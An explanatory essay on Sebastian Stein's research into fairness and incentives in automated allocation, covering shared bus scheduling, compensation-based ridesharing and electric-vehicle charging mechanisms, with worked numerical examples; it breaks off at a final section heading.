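# Sebastian Stein on fairness in autonomous allocation and on-demand transport

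## Stein's research and the meanings of fairness it draws on

Sebastian Stein is a professor in the School of Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. He works on multiagent systems, in which many agents interact, each pursuing its own aims, which partly conflict with those of others. An agent is a person, or software acting for a person or firm. The project page University of Southampton's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems* also lists mechanism design among his interests. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reported wishes into a decision and, sometimes, payments. In November 2020 Stein won a five-year Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship worth £1.4 million, one of 15 awarded in that round, according to University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* (2020). It funds his work on what he calls citizen-centric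 systems, which are AI systems designed around the people they affect, who keep control of their data and can question the decisions. He has done almost all of this work jointly, often with his Southampton colleagues Enrico Gerding and Vahid Yazdanpanah.

Much of Stein's research concerns allocation, meaning decisions about who gets which share of a limited resource, and when. If several minibus passengers want to leave from different stops at about the same time, no route suits all of them, so the software that plans the route also decides who waits. *Fair and efficient ride-scheduling* (Ong, Protopapas and colleagues, 2024), a bus-scheduling study that Stein co-wrote, points out that the route with the lowest total travelling and waiting time may leave a few passengers with a much longer trip. Driverless taxis already pose a version of this problem at scale, because even when a car carries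 one party at a time, somebody gets the nearest car and somebody else waits for the next. Waymo, the Alphabet-owned operator, had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and by its own count gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

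### Measuring who gets what

To compare plans, researchers first give each person a utility, a number for how well a plan suits that person. In the bus study, utility runs from 0 to 1, and a rider who is picked up and dropped off exactly when she wanted scores 1. This work measures efficiency by utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of everyone's utilities (or the average, which ranks plans for a fixed group in the same order). Adding utilities requires the substantial assumption that 0.6 for one rider counts as much as 0.6 for another.

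The sum contains no information about how the riders divide it between them. For that, Ong and colleagues use the Gini index, which economists know best as a measure of inequality in wealth. For N people with utilities U₁ to U_N, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| ÷ (2N × Σᵢ Uᵢ)

The numerator adds up the gaps in utility between every ordered pair of people, so each pair of riders counts twice. The denominator is 2N times the total utility. G is therefore the average gap over all N² pairs (including each person paired with herself, at a gap of zero), divided by twice the average utility. It is 0 when everyone has the same utility. When one person has all of it, G is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.99 for a hundred people but only 0.67 for three, so an index "near 1" is possible only in a large group.

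Suppose three riders share a bus and the software has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Rider 1 | Rider 2 | Rider 3 | Sum | Gini index | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 0 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

In Plan A, riders 1 and 2 do equally well, and rider 3 is 0.6 below each of them. Those two gaps, each counted in both directions, add up to 2.4. Dividing this by 2 × 3 × 2.1 = 12.6 gives about 0.19.

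Software that maximises the sum of utilities chooses Plan A. Moving to Plan B would lower total utility by 0.15, or about 7 per cent, taking 0.25 from each of riders 1 and 2 and giving 0.35 to rider 3. Whether that is a good trade is a moral question that arithmetic can't settle. Plan C has the same perfect Gini index as Plan B, so it ranks above Plan A by that index alone, yet every rider is worse off in it than in Plan A. A low Gini index therefore shows little unless total utility is also known. *Fair and Efficient Ride Scheduling* notes in a footnote that the index would be 0 even if all utilities were negligible, as long as they were equal.

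Max-min fairness, the aim of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, avoids this problem. The lowest utility is 0.65 in Plan B, 0.3 in Plan A and 0.2 in Plan C, so a max-min planner chooses B and prefers A to C. But max-min fairness ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off person. A fourth plan with utilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.64 would have a sum of 2.54, far above Plan B's 1.95, yet a max-min planner would reject it because its worst-off rider would be 0.01 below Plan B's.

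Both the sum and the Gini index compare one person's utility with another's. Envy-freeness avoids this comparison by requiring only that nobody, judging by their own preferences, would rather have another person's share than their own. Suppose Plan A collects riders 1 and 2 at eight o'clock and rider 3 at nine. If rider 3 also wanted to leave at eight, she envies the others. If she wanted to leave at ten, she prefers her nine o'clock pick-up to theirs and does not envy them, despite the large gap in utility.

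But envy-freeness is often impractical. If two people want one free seat, the only envy-free allocation leaves it empty. Theorists have therefore relaxed the condition to "envy-freeness up to one resource", which allows a person to envy another if removing a single item from the other's share would end the envy. In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) show that a direct counterpart of even this relaxed condition can be impossible to meet when people start with different levels of utility and every item must be handed out. They propose a weaker condition that an allocation can always satisfy, and give an efficient algorithm for finding one. The result concerns indivisible goods in general, but it seems relevant here because people who use a transport service rarely start in equal positions.

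Stein does not present any one of these measures as the right one. In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue that what people consider fair varies with the person and the setting, and that researchers should work with others to develop measures for each domain. They give the example of pricing, where people may consider fixed prices equitable in healthcare but accept transport fares that rise and fall with supply.

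### When riders misreport their wishes

All of these measures need utilities, which the software mostly has to get from the riders or from apps that answer for them. Stein and Yazdanpanah warn that people may misrepresent their preferences for personal benefit, and the three-rider table shows how easily this can happen.

Suppose the software follows the max-min aim and would choose Plan B. Rider 1 prefers Plan A, so she reports that Plan B is worth only 0.2 to her. The lowest reported utility is now 0.2 in Plan B and 0.3 in Plan A, so the software switches to Plan A, which appears to protect the worst-off rider. Rider 1's actual utility rises from 0.65 to 0.9, while Rider 3's falls from 0.65 to 0.3.

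Riders can also manipulate a rule that maximises the sum of utilities. If everyone reports honestly, the rule picks Plan A, and only rider 3 has a reason to lie. If she reports her utility in Plan A as 0.1 instead of 0.3, the reported sum falls to 1.9, below Plan B's 1.95, so the rule picks Plan B and she gets 0.65.

A mechanism is strategyproof when nobody gains by misreporting their wishes. Payments are one way to achieve this. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the software maximises the reported sum and charges each person for the loss her presence causes the others. If Rider 3 lied, the bus would switch from Plan A to Plan B, and the other two riders' total would fall from 1.8 to 1.3. She would owe 0.5 for a gain of 0.35, so she does better by telling the truth. When everyone reports honestly, Riders 1 and 2 owe 0.1 each, because if either were absent, Plan B would serve the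 remaining two riders better.

This works only if riders can weigh utility against money, and a fare that one passenger hardly notices may be more than another can afford. It also doesn't make the outcome more equal, since Rider 3 is still at 0.3 even though she now has an incentive to be honest.

Strategyproofness is possible without payments too. The software can draw a random order and have each person, in turn, take the remaining slot she likes best. Nothing she says can change her place in the order, so she has no reason to choose anything but the slot she wants most.

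### Outcome, procedure and time

A random order also shows the difference between two meanings of "fair", fairness of outcome and fairness of procedure. Fairness of outcome concerns what people end up with, and the Gini index, max-min fairness and envy-freeness are all about this. Fairness of procedure concerns how the decision was made, including whether everyone had the same chance or the same vote, and whether a person who lost out can find out why and object. A random order gives each rider an equal chance of choosing first, but the results can still be very unequal. Ong and colleagues make this point about a randomised procedure they use as a benchmark, in which the riders who get their places first tend to benefit most.

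A poor procedure can also produce an equal outcome, as it would if an official gave everyone identical slots on a whim, with no reasons and no appeal. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein address both outcome and procedure in *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team*, a May 2024 submission to a UK parliamentary committee. They call for fair and equitable decisions, transparent processes, and some recourse for people who have been treated unfairly. They add that public bodies should keep monitoring a system after they deploy it, since disparities may emerge over time.

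That last point can change the verdict on a plan. Suppose the same three riders share the bus for three days, and Plan A comes in three versions, each of which inconveniences a different rider and suits the other two. The Gini index for each day is then 0.19. If rider 3 gets the bad slot every time, the three-day totals are 2.7, 2.7 and 0.9, and the index for the whole period is also 0.19. If the bad slot rotates, everyone finishes with 2.1, which is more than the 1.95 they would get from three days of Plan B, and the index for the period is 0. But the daily index is the same whether the bad slot rotates or always goes to rider 3, and in both cases it is less equal than under Plan B.

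A fresh lottery each day is a weaker remedy than rotation. The procedure is fair, and each rider gets the same 2.1 on average. But the draws are independent, so there is a one-in-nine chance that the same rider gets the bad slot on all three days.

Fairness also depends on when it is measured. In *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026) study max-min fairness over many rounds. They distinguish between maximising the worst-off agent's utility at the end of all the rounds and maximising it at the end of every round. In the bus example, these aims conflict. After one day, the worst-off rider's utility is 0.3 under rotation and 0.65 under Plan B; after two days, it is 1.2 and 1.3. Rotation comes out ahead only on the third day, too late for a passenger who has moved away by then. Lim and colleagues also find that computing the best sequence is intractable in general under either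 aim, but they give approximate methods, and efficient solutions for some special cases.

Another weakness of rotation is that it assumes the planner knows who will come back. Allocation is "online", in the technical sense, when requests arrive over time and the software must answer each one before it knows the later ones. A seat promised at 8:00 is no longer available to someone with a more pressing need who asks at 8:05. *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time* (2022) describes how a platform that takes the best immediate reward at every step can repeatedly leave the same agents worse off and build up a "fairness debt" that is hard to correct later.

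Keeping a complete record of who has lost out may not suit software that has to learn its policy from experience. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness* (2025) reports experiments in which learning failed with perfect recall of the past but succeeded when older outcomes were given less weight. Discounting the past is also a moral choice, because the longer ago the system treated someone badly, the less that treatment affects its later decisions.

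Stein's fellowship project, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), set out to work on problems of this kind. According to the project, existing work on fairness and explanation in AI "typically deals with simple one-shot problems". CCAIS aims to study sequences of decisions whose long-term consequences, including those for fairness, may not be apparent at first, and to give the people affected some information about whether the system is deciding fairly. These are still aims rather than results. The bus study, for example, plans a single day's service for a fixed group of riders, so its Gini figures cannot show whether the same people would lose out again the next day.

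## Planning a shared bus route around riders' wishes

Route-planning software usually minimises a total, such as all passengers' travelling and waiting time, which can mean much longer trips for a few. Some planners cap each passenger's wait or add a term for overall satisfaction, but in *Fair and Efficient Ride Scheduling*, Ong, Protopapas, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and Stein object that this does not guarantee fairness. A cap still lets the same few people wait up to the limit, and overall satisfaction has the same problem as any other total. Adding up minutes also treats a minute as mattering equally to everyone, when a ten-minute delay may make one passenger miss a train and hardly bother another. Ong and colleagues therefore build the timetable from the day's requests, each for a pick-up and a drop-off at particular stations and times.

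### What a delay costs each rider

They work out each rider's utility from the finished timetable:

U = (β^d + β^a) ÷ 2

Here d is the number of minutes between the departure the rider wanted and the one she got, a is the same gap for her arrival, and β is her patience, a number between 0 and 1. Leaving early lowers the timetable's score as much as leaving late. A perfectly timed pick-up and a perfectly timed drop-off are each worth half a point, and each minute of error in either one multiplies its half point by β.

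Ong and colleagues give the example of two riders who each leave 20 minutes off their preferred departure time and arrive 10 minutes off their preferred arrival time. The rider with a β of 0.95 has a utility of about 0.48, compared with about 0.12 for the rider with a β of 0.85.

Both of these riders are more patient than the average simulated rider. In the "balanced" population the average β is 0.5, at which a pick-up five minutes off the requested time keeps 3 per cent of its value. Even in the "mostly patient" population the average is 0.83, slightly below that of the less patient rider in the example. Most simulated riders therefore get either nearly exact service or almost no value from the ride.

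### Six ways to build a timetable

The simplest method, randomised greedy, starts with an empty timetable and puts the riders in random order. For each rider, the software checks every existing stop at her station and every point where it could add one. It picks the option closest to her preferred departure time, then chooses her drop-off in the same way. A new stop cannot delay the bus's departure from the next stop. This rule protects riders who already have their times and avoids recalculating the whole day, but riders later in the order must fit into the remaining gaps.

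Greedy++ fixes pick-ups in the random order and then drop-offs in the reverse order, so the rider who chose her pick-up last chooses her drop-off first. Suppose two riders compete for the same slots, and whoever chooses first gets a perfect time while the other gets a useless one. Plain greedy gives them utilities of 1 and 0, for a Gini index of 0.5. Greedy++ gives each rider one perfect time, so both have a utility of 0.5. Total utility is still 1, but the Gini index falls to 0. This example treats pick-up and drop-off times as independent, whereas on a real trip a rider who boards late cannot arrive early.

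The remaining four methods are versions of iterative voting, which works in rounds:

1. Each rider who still needs a pick-up proposes the stop that would suit her best, given the timetable so far. A rider who has a pick-up but no drop-off proposes a drop-off.
2. The riders rank all the proposals.
3. A voting rule selects one proposal, and the software adds it to the timetable.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has both a pick-up and a drop-off.

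An app can do all of this for the rider once she has answered questions about her preferences. It can compare stops at her own station by their times. In the model, she can board only at that station, so in the simulations the app ranks stops at other stations by how close they are to hers.

Riders' patience affects none of these decisions. For any β strictly between 0 and 1, the best stop at a rider's station is the one nearest to the time she asked for, and her ranking of other stations depends only on distance. So none of the six methods makes a patient rider wait so that an impatient one doesn't have to. β matters only when the researchers score the result, which fits their finding that changing the riders' patience made little difference to how the methods compared.

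The four versions of iterative voting differ only in the voting rule. Popularity, or plurality, counts first choices. Borda awards points by rank, for example 2, 1 and 0 with three candidates. The harmonic rule awards 1, ½ and ⅓, so a first choice is worth twice as much as a second. Instant runoff removes the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to the next choice on each, and repeats until one candidate is left.

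Suppose five riders vote on stops a, b and c, and b lies between the other two. Two riders rank them a > b > c, two rank them c > b > a, and one ranks them b > c > a.

| Rule | Stop a | Stop b | Stop c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 2 | 1 | 2 | a and c tie |
| Borda | 4 | 6 | 5 | b |
| Harmonic | 3 | 3 | 3.17 | c |
| Instant runoff | 2 | eliminated first | 3 | c |

Only Borda picks b, which is the first choice of one rider and the second choice of the other four.

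### What the simulations found

Ong and colleagues tested the methods on a map of 66 bus stops in Westminster, central London. One bus runs for 24 hours at a constant 13 km/h, and 80 per cent of requests fall in a morning peak from 7:00 to 9:20 or an evening peak from 17:00 to 19:00. The number of riders ranges from 25 to 200 in steps of 25. The population is balanced, mostly patient, mostly impatient, or a mixture of very patient and very impatient riders. Riders either travel between random stops all day or, at peak times, use only 10 or 20 randomly chosen "hotspots". The researchers ran each of the 96 resulting settings 100 times and averaged the utilities and the Gini index.

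Without hotspots, instant runoff did best on both measures. An appendix compares the methods in pairs using t-tests, which check whether a difference in averages could easily be due to chance. In the balanced population, instant runoff had higher welfare than every other method with at least 95 per cent confidence once there were 100 riders, and with 99 per cent confidence above 125. These percentages don't measure how much better off the riders were, because even a small lead can pass the test if it is consistent enough. Some of the appendix's thousands of comparisons would also look significant by luck, so the repeated pattern across settings is better evidence than any single comparison.

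With hotspots, greedy++ was the best method on both measures in most settings. The researchers attribute this to the concentration of demand, which leaves few sensible places to put a stop, so a greedy choice is usually a good one. Instant runoff was a little behind, while Borda and the harmonic rule were clearly the weakest. Borda was almost always the worst method on both measures, and Ong and colleagues advise against using it in practice.

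They also suggest that a city could use fixed routes for predictable demand and small flexible buses for the rest. The flexible buses would then serve the less predictable demand, so the results without hotspots are probably more relevant to them. In the appendix they call instant runoff the clear winner when demand is unpredictable.

### Why fairness and efficiency rose together

The methods that did well on total utility also tended to do well on the Gini index, so the study shows no simple trade-off between efficiency and fairness. Greedy++, which the researchers designed to be fairer than plain greedy, was slightly better on both measures in almost all cases. Instant runoff had the same advantage over the popularity method.

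An earlier version of the work, a short 2022 workshop paper by Ong, Protopapas and colleagues titled *Preference-Aware Dynamic Ridesharing*, suggested the opposite. In its preliminary simulations, the plain greedy method had the highest total utility and the methods designed for fairness had the lowest Gini indices. Those methods included Borda voting, which was the least fair method in the 2024 study. The 2024 study covers many more settings and deserves more weight, but it does not discuss the reversal.

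The newer result does not show that fairness never requires a lower sum, because all six methods are shortcuts that build a timetable piece by piece. None of them searches for the highest possible sum or the lowest possible Gini index. If their timetables fall well short of what is possible, a better shortcut can easily improve both measures. A planner faces a trade-off only when no available timetable would improve both at once, as with Plans A and B in the three-rider example.

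The steep utility function also links the two measures. Suppose a share p of the riders get a utility of 1 and the rest get 0. Average utility is then p and the Gini index is 1 − p, so any method that serves more riders on time must improve both. The link is looser in the simulations, because a rider with a well-timed pick-up and a badly timed drop-off has a utility near 0.5. But it probably explains some of the agreement between the measures, and the results might have been different if riders had minded delays less.

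### Why Borda did badly

Ong and colleagues explain Borda's failure with a case like the five-rider vote. Roughly half the riders want one station, half want another, and one rider wants a station in between. The station in between wins under Borda because it is nearly everyone's second choice, although it suits almost nobody. They argue that this lowers the sum of utilities and increases inequality.

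The five-rider example provides a check on both claims. Suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.1 and a third choice 0. Borda's winner, b, gives one rider 1 and four riders 0.1, for a total utility of 1.4 and a Gini index of 0.51. Instant runoff's winner, c, gives two riders 1, one rider 0.1 and two riders 0, for a total of 2.1 and a Gini index of 0.57. Borda's total is a third lower, as the explanation predicts, but its outcome is more equal. It is also better by the max-min standard, since its worst-off riders get 0.1 instead of 0.

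With these numbers, the explanation accounts for the lost efficiency but not for the greater inequality in a single round. If a second choice is worth less than about 0.07, however, Borda's outcome is also the more unequal one. At 0.05, for instance, the Gini index is 0.63 for b, Borda's outcome, and 0.59 for c.

In the simulation, riders can board only at their own station, so a stop at b is of no direct use to someone waiting at a or c, however close it is. This pushes the value of a second choice towards the bottom of that range, but Borda effectively gives a stop points for being near riders who can't board there. If second choices are worth 0, the index is 0.8 for b and 0.6 for c.

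One round fills only part of the timetable. The riders who lose get their stops in later rounds, and their final utilities depend on what is left by then. A stop for one rider uses time the bus could have spent on a stop for several, and new stops are not allowed to delay the ones after them, so single-rider stops may do more harm as the timetable fills. This could plausibly be how poor choices in single rounds lead to high inequality by the end of the day, but the study does not track it.

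### How far the results reach

The riders are simulated, and nobody has asked real passengers whether the formula describes how they feel about a late bus or whether they would accept a timetable that changes every day. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the public would accept the technology.

The bus in the model always has a free seat, never meets traffic and travels in a straight line between stops, so riders compete only for its time. With 200 riders, about 160 want to travel during peaks that total four hours and twenty minutes, and each needs a pick-up and a drop-off. Unsurprisingly, performance fell in most cases as the number of riders grew. A real operator would send a second bus, but the study doesn't cover how to share riders between vehicles. The software also has every request before it starts, whereas a real service would receive some during the day.

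The comparison covers six methods but leaves out both a fixed timetable and the total-time planner that the researchers object to. The results therefore show how the new methods rank against one another, but not how much riders would gain by switching from an ordinary bus.

A weakness of the Gini index here is that it partly measures differences in patience. The two riders in the worked example got identical service, 20 minutes off at one end of the trip and 10 at the other, yet their utilities of 0.48 and 0.12 give an index of 0.30. That result is unfair if fairness requires equal satisfaction, which is the standard the index uses, but not if it requires only equal treatment. The planning methods don't take patience into account.

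Privacy depends on a trusted central service. Under the greedy methods, riders send it their stations, preferred times and patience, and it keeps this information from other riders. Under iterative voting, they send it only proposals and rankings. But each proposal includes the rider's station and a time close to the one she wants, so the service could still infer a good deal about her.

Riders may also misreport their wishes, and the study does not claim that any of the methods is strategyproof. Exaggerating impatience would not help a rider, because the methods do not use it, but a false ranking can. In the five-rider vote, instant runoff picks c, which is worth 0 to the two riders who want a. If one of them moves b to the top of her ranking, a has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. The other rider's ballot then passes to b, which beats c by three votes to two. With second choices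 worth 0.1, the rider who lied gains 0.1, and the group's total falls from 2.1 to 1.4.

### Several vehicles and fairness to drivers

Stein and his colleagues have also planned routes for several vehicles at once, this time considering fairness among drivers. *Sustainability-Oriented Route Generation for Ridesharing Services* (2023), by Liu, Yazdanpanah and colleagues including Stein and Gerding, aims to reduce riders' total travelling time, riders' total waiting time, excess distance, cost, emissions, and the Gini index of the vehicles' working hours. The Gini index, the only measure of equality, shows how evenly drivers share the work. No measure captures how waiting is divided among riders. In a driverless fleet, the index would compare the workloads of machines and would matter much less morally.

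The method is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of random plans and improves it by trial and selection. Each plan assigns every rider to a vehicle, with a priority for pick-up and drop-off. The algorithm makes new plans by joining half of one plan to half of another and randomly changing some of the assignments. It keeps a varied set of plans that score well on different aims, so nobody has to decide in advance how much emissions matter compared with waiting time.

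Liu and colleagues compared the results with a simple dispatcher that sends the nearest vehicle to each rider in turn and drives them straight to their destination. In a test with 53 riders and three vehicles with three seats each, pursuing all six aims together cut distance and cost by 8.9 per cent, while pursuing only those two cut them by 16.9 per cent. But riders had longer waits and longer trips than under the dispatcher, which is hard to beat on travelling time because it never makes a detour.

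The drivers' hours were also less equal than under the dispatcher, except when the algorithm optimised only for equal hours, which reduced inequality by 65.7 per cent. Riders' travelling time then rose the most, and the reverse happened when the algorithm optimised for short travelling times. Fairness and efficiency clearly conflict here, but the conflict is between fairness to drivers and convenience for riders, which the bus study did not test.

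The algorithm produces a set of plans that can differ greatly. In a test with 16 riders and ten vehicles, total waiting time was about eleven times as long in the worst of the ten plans as in the best. Liu and colleagues propose letting riders vote on which plan to use, as they might in the bus study. But drivers would have no vote, even though their hours are the study's only measure of fairness.

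## Sharing rides and charging points as requests arrive

Unlike the bus planner, an on-demand service doesn't have every request in advance, so serving one customer now may prevent it from serving another later. *Fair Online Allocation of Perishable Goods* (2019), by Gerding, Perez-Diaz and colleagues, uses an example about charging electric cars to prove that no algorithm can fully solve this problem. Stein was not a co-author.

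A station can supply two units of electricity an hour, and any unused units are lost. Car A stays for four hours, needs two units and can take only one an hour. Car B also needs two units but can take both in one hour, and it leaves after two hours. In the first hour, the station can use its full supply by giving one unit to each car or both to B. The better choice depends on which cars arrive later.

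| Choice in hour 1 | One more car comes, for hour 2 only | Two more cars come, one for hour 3 and one for hour 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both units to B | 6 of 6 units delivered | 7 of 8 |
| One unit each to A and B | 5 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

Each newcomer wants two units and stays for one hour. If one arrives in hour 2, the station should have filled B first, because after an even split B and the newcomer together need three units that hour and the station can supply only two. If newcomers arrive in hours 3 and 4, the even split was right, because it lets A finish before they arrive. The station has to choose before it knows which will happen, so no rule always delivers the most energy, and none always fully charges the most cars.

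A rule can still do well on average, and it can protect people who have already booked from the effects of later requests.

### A shared car that pays for delays

Protopapas, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decentralised Mechanisms for Dynamic Ridesharing*, build that protection into the fares. Stein and Gerding are the other two authors. They have in mind a not-for-profit public service that wants more people to share cars. A rider's utility is

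U = −v × delay − fare

The delay is how much later she arrives than if a private car had picked her up the moment she asked and driven her straight there. Her value of time, v, is how much money one time step of delay costs her. A utility of 0 would mean an immediate, direct and free ride, so utilities are normally negative.

No central planner assigns riders to cars. Each car's software makes an offer and the rider chooses one, without any forecast of who will ask next:

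1. The rider sends her pick-up point, destination and value of time.
2. Each available car tries adding her two stops at different points in its route, keeping its existing stops in order.
3. It prices each option. The fare is any extra running cost plus compensation for each booked passenger whom the detour delays, at that passenger's own value of time.
4. The car offers the newcomer the option that suits her best, and she picks the best offer from all the cars. She must decide at once and can't change cars later, though her route may change.

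In the researchers' example, driving one block takes one time step and costs £1, and every rider values a step at £1. Rider 1 has paid £12 and is due to arrive at step 12. At step 5, when she is already on board, rider 2 asks for a trip that would take five steps by direct car. (The table corrects small arithmetic slips in the published example, which don't affect the choice.)

| Offer to rider 2 | Steps until arrival | Running cost | Compensation | Utility |
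|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same car, rider 2 gets out first | 11 | £8 | £8 | −22 |
| Same car, rider 1 gets out first | 13 | £6 | £2 | −16 |
| Same car, after rider 1's trip ends | 15 | £8 | £0 | −18 |
| Empty car from the nearer depot | 14 | £14 | £0 | −23 |

Rider 2 takes the second offer. Rider 1 arrives two steps late and receives £2, which leaves her utility unchanged. After compensation, the riders have paid £10 and £8, which exactly covers the car's 18 steps of driving.

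Protopapas and colleagues prove that no rider ever ends up with a lower utility than she was promised when she booked. Fares also always cover the cost of running a car while it has bookings. The mechanism is strategyproof, but only for "myopic" riders, who ignore others who may request rides later.

A rider who looks ahead can gain by waiting. Suppose a car is at stop 0 on a straight road, and riders at stops 1 and 2 both want to reach stop 10. The rider at stop 1 asks first and pays £10 for the whole drive. The other asks one step later and pays nothing, because the car is passing her stop anyway. The researchers calculate that if the first rider waited to ask until the other had booked, her utility would be −6 instead of −11. A rider who expects to share the car also seems to have a reason to exaggerate her value of time, since her compensation depends on it.

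The guarantee also allows unequal fares. In the example, two people make almost the same trip in the same car, but one pays the entire fare because she requested her ride a moment earlier.

### Who gains in the ride-sharing simulations

The researchers compared the mechanism with two simpler services in simulations of 100 to 1,000 riders on a 50-by-50 grid. One works like a taxi service: each car finishes its existing bookings before serving a new rider, who pays the cost of her ride. The other takes 10 per cent off the fare for sharing with one other rider and 20 per cent for sharing with more, but pays nothing to the passengers it delays.

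With up to 10 cars and a new request every five steps on average, the compensation mechanism gave riders about 14 per cent higher utility than the taxi service, which came second. The lead grew to about 50 per cent in a busier test with up to 20 cars, a request every two steps and riders who minded delay more. In an extended version of the paper, Protopapas and colleagues add a test with cars of different sizes and running costs, where the lead was 75 per cent. Utilities are negative, so higher utility means a smaller combined burden of fares and delays. The discount service made the most attractive offers at booking but did not keep to them. Journeys under the other two services were about 20 per cent faster than under the discount service in the first test and 40 per cent faster in the second.

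Much of the higher average probably comes from shifting delay onto riders who value their time less. Compensation cannot raise the average, because one rider pays what another receives. In the first test, journey times and driving time per rider were also close to the taxi service's.

The study measures the fairness of the results by the utility of the worst-off rider and by the Gini index. The compensation mechanism was slightly better than the taxi service on both measures in the first two tests. In the third, it was again better for the worst-off rider, but the taxi service had the lower Gini index. No step of the mechanism is designed to make outcomes equal, and the proofs do not guarantee that they will be.

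The Gini index is also harder to interpret here, because it describes how unequally riders share a loss. If two riders have losses of 10 and 20, the index is 0.17. If both losses then fall by 5, the index rises to 0.25, although both riders are better off and the gap between them is the same.

### Paying for a charging slot

Stein has worked on the same problem with charging points. *Mechanism Design for Efficient Offline and Online Allocation of Electric Vehicles* (Rigas, Gerding and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, describes software that assigns cars to stations across a city. Each driver reports a day ahead when she will arrive, how much energy she needs and the most she would pay for it. Charging a car with less than it needs is counted as having no value. The software picks the set of cars with the highest total reported value, after subtracting the cost of electricity and a penalty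 for using more or less than the stations agreed with their supplier.

The researchers combine this selection with either a fixed price or a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each person for the loss they cause others, as in the three-rider example. Suppose a station has two slots, and three drivers would pay up to £9, £6 and £4.

At a fixed price of £3, all three want a slot, and the software should choose the first two. But if the third driver claims that a slot is worth £10 to her, she gets one for £1 less than its true value to her and shuts out the honest driver who valued it at £6. Rigas and colleagues found that untruthful drivers can charge in place of truthful ones under their fixed-price rule.

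Under VCG, the first two drivers owe £4 each, because if either stayed away, the third driver would get a slot she values at £4. Neither can lower her bill by reporting a smaller value, since the bill depends only on what the others report. If the third driver claimed £10, she would displace the £6 driver and owe £6 for a slot she values at £4. Rigas and colleagues prove that drivers also can't gain by misreporting under their version, which takes account of the stations' costs as well.

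Rigas and colleagues found that VCG, which encourages honesty, served only slightly more cars than the fixed price, up to 2.2 per cent. At congested stations, VCG set higher prices, which raised the stations' profit and lowered drivers' utility. It is also harder to compute, so it handled tens of stations and hundreds of cars, while the fixed-price rule could handle hundreds of stations and thousands of cars.

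The online version collects requests and runs the same optimisation at set times of day, so drivers wait for an answer. On average it served 95.6 per cent as many cars as the version that knows every request in advance. This loss of efficiency is small, but the average doesn't show whether the drivers who miss out are mostly those who ask late. The study's main measures are cars served, prices, profit and drivers' utility, so it covers efficiency and incentives but not fairness.

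Not knowing future requests may worsen results more in other settings. In simulations of Berlin in *Coordinating Charging Request Allocation* (2025), by other researchers, VCG payments cut the total cost to society by 52 per cent when all requests were known in advance and by 42 per cent when requests were handled as they arrived. Payments are still a common way to keep drivers honest, and Anandanarayanan, Nath and Misra also use them in *Truthful and Welfare-maximizing Resource Scheduling with Application to Electric Vehicles*.

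### When drivers differ in wealth

VCG gives the slots to the people who would pay most, who are the people who need them most only if a pound matters equally to everyone. Suppose the £4 driver is a care worker who must charge her car to reach a night shift, and a pound matters three times as much to her as to the other two drivers. On their scale, a slot is worth £12 to her, more than it is to either of them, but VCG still doesn't give her one. Truthful reporting doesn't help, because she has already reported truthfully what she can afford.

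The ride-sharing mechanism has a similar bias. In the first test, riders valued their time at between £1 and £10 per step. Delaying a passenger by ten steps therefore costs a newcomer £10 if the passenger has the lowest value of time and £100 if she has the highest. If poorer passengers put a lower price on their time, they will face more of the detours. Compensation covers the loss at their own valuation, so by the study's measure they are no worse off than promised, but they still spend longer in the car.

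### Charging without money

Gerding and colleagues avoid payments because drivers may find it a burden to work out and report what electricity is worth to them. Drivers report only their departure time, how much energy they need and how fast their car can charge. Without monetary values, the system cannot maximise the sum of utilities, so the researchers look instead at how much energy the station delivers, how many cars leave fully charged, and how many drivers envy another.

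They say theirs is the first extension of envy-freeness to people who come and go. Write qᵢ for what driver i needs, rᵢ for the most her car can take in an hour, and xᵢ,ₜ for what it gets in hour t. She envies driver j if

min(qᵢ, Σₜ min(rᵢ, xⱼ,ₜ)) > Σₜ xᵢ,ₜ

where both sums run over the hours when her own car is there. The left side is how much of j's electricity she could have used, and the right side is what she got. Suppose she arrives at midnight and leaves with three units, while a neighbour's car gets six, four of them before midnight. She could have used at most two of the neighbour's units, so she has no reason for envy.

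Equal sharing, which gives every car present the same amount each hour up to what it can use, always meets this condition. But in simulations of overnight charging it delivered only 13 per cent as much energy as the best possible plan, whereas the other methods delivered between 95 and 100 per cent.

That gap is probably much larger because the model allocates electricity in whole units of 3 kWh. If ten units are available and twenty cars are waiting, an equal share is less than one unit, so no car gets any. If a station can divide its power more finely, equal sharing should waste far less, although many cars might still leave only partly charged.

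The best compromise was a method that makes a new plan every hour for the cars present. Each plan is designed to deliver as much energy and fully charge as many cars as possible, starting as early as possible. The method fully charged more than 96 per cent as many cars as a planner with perfect foresight, and only equal sharing left fewer drivers envious. Among the methods that make good use of the supply, the most efficient was therefore also the fairest, much as in the bus study. Efficiency and fairness conflict only when the station has to eliminate envy completely.

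Drivers still have an incentive to lie when the system doesn't use money. If the station serves the earliest departures first, for example, a driver may gain by claiming that she has to leave sooner. The system avoids favouring wealthier drivers by ignoring how much a charge matters to each person, so it also can't distinguish a care worker who must get to her shift from someone who needs the same charge for a car that will sit idle.

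### Learning to be fair over many decisions

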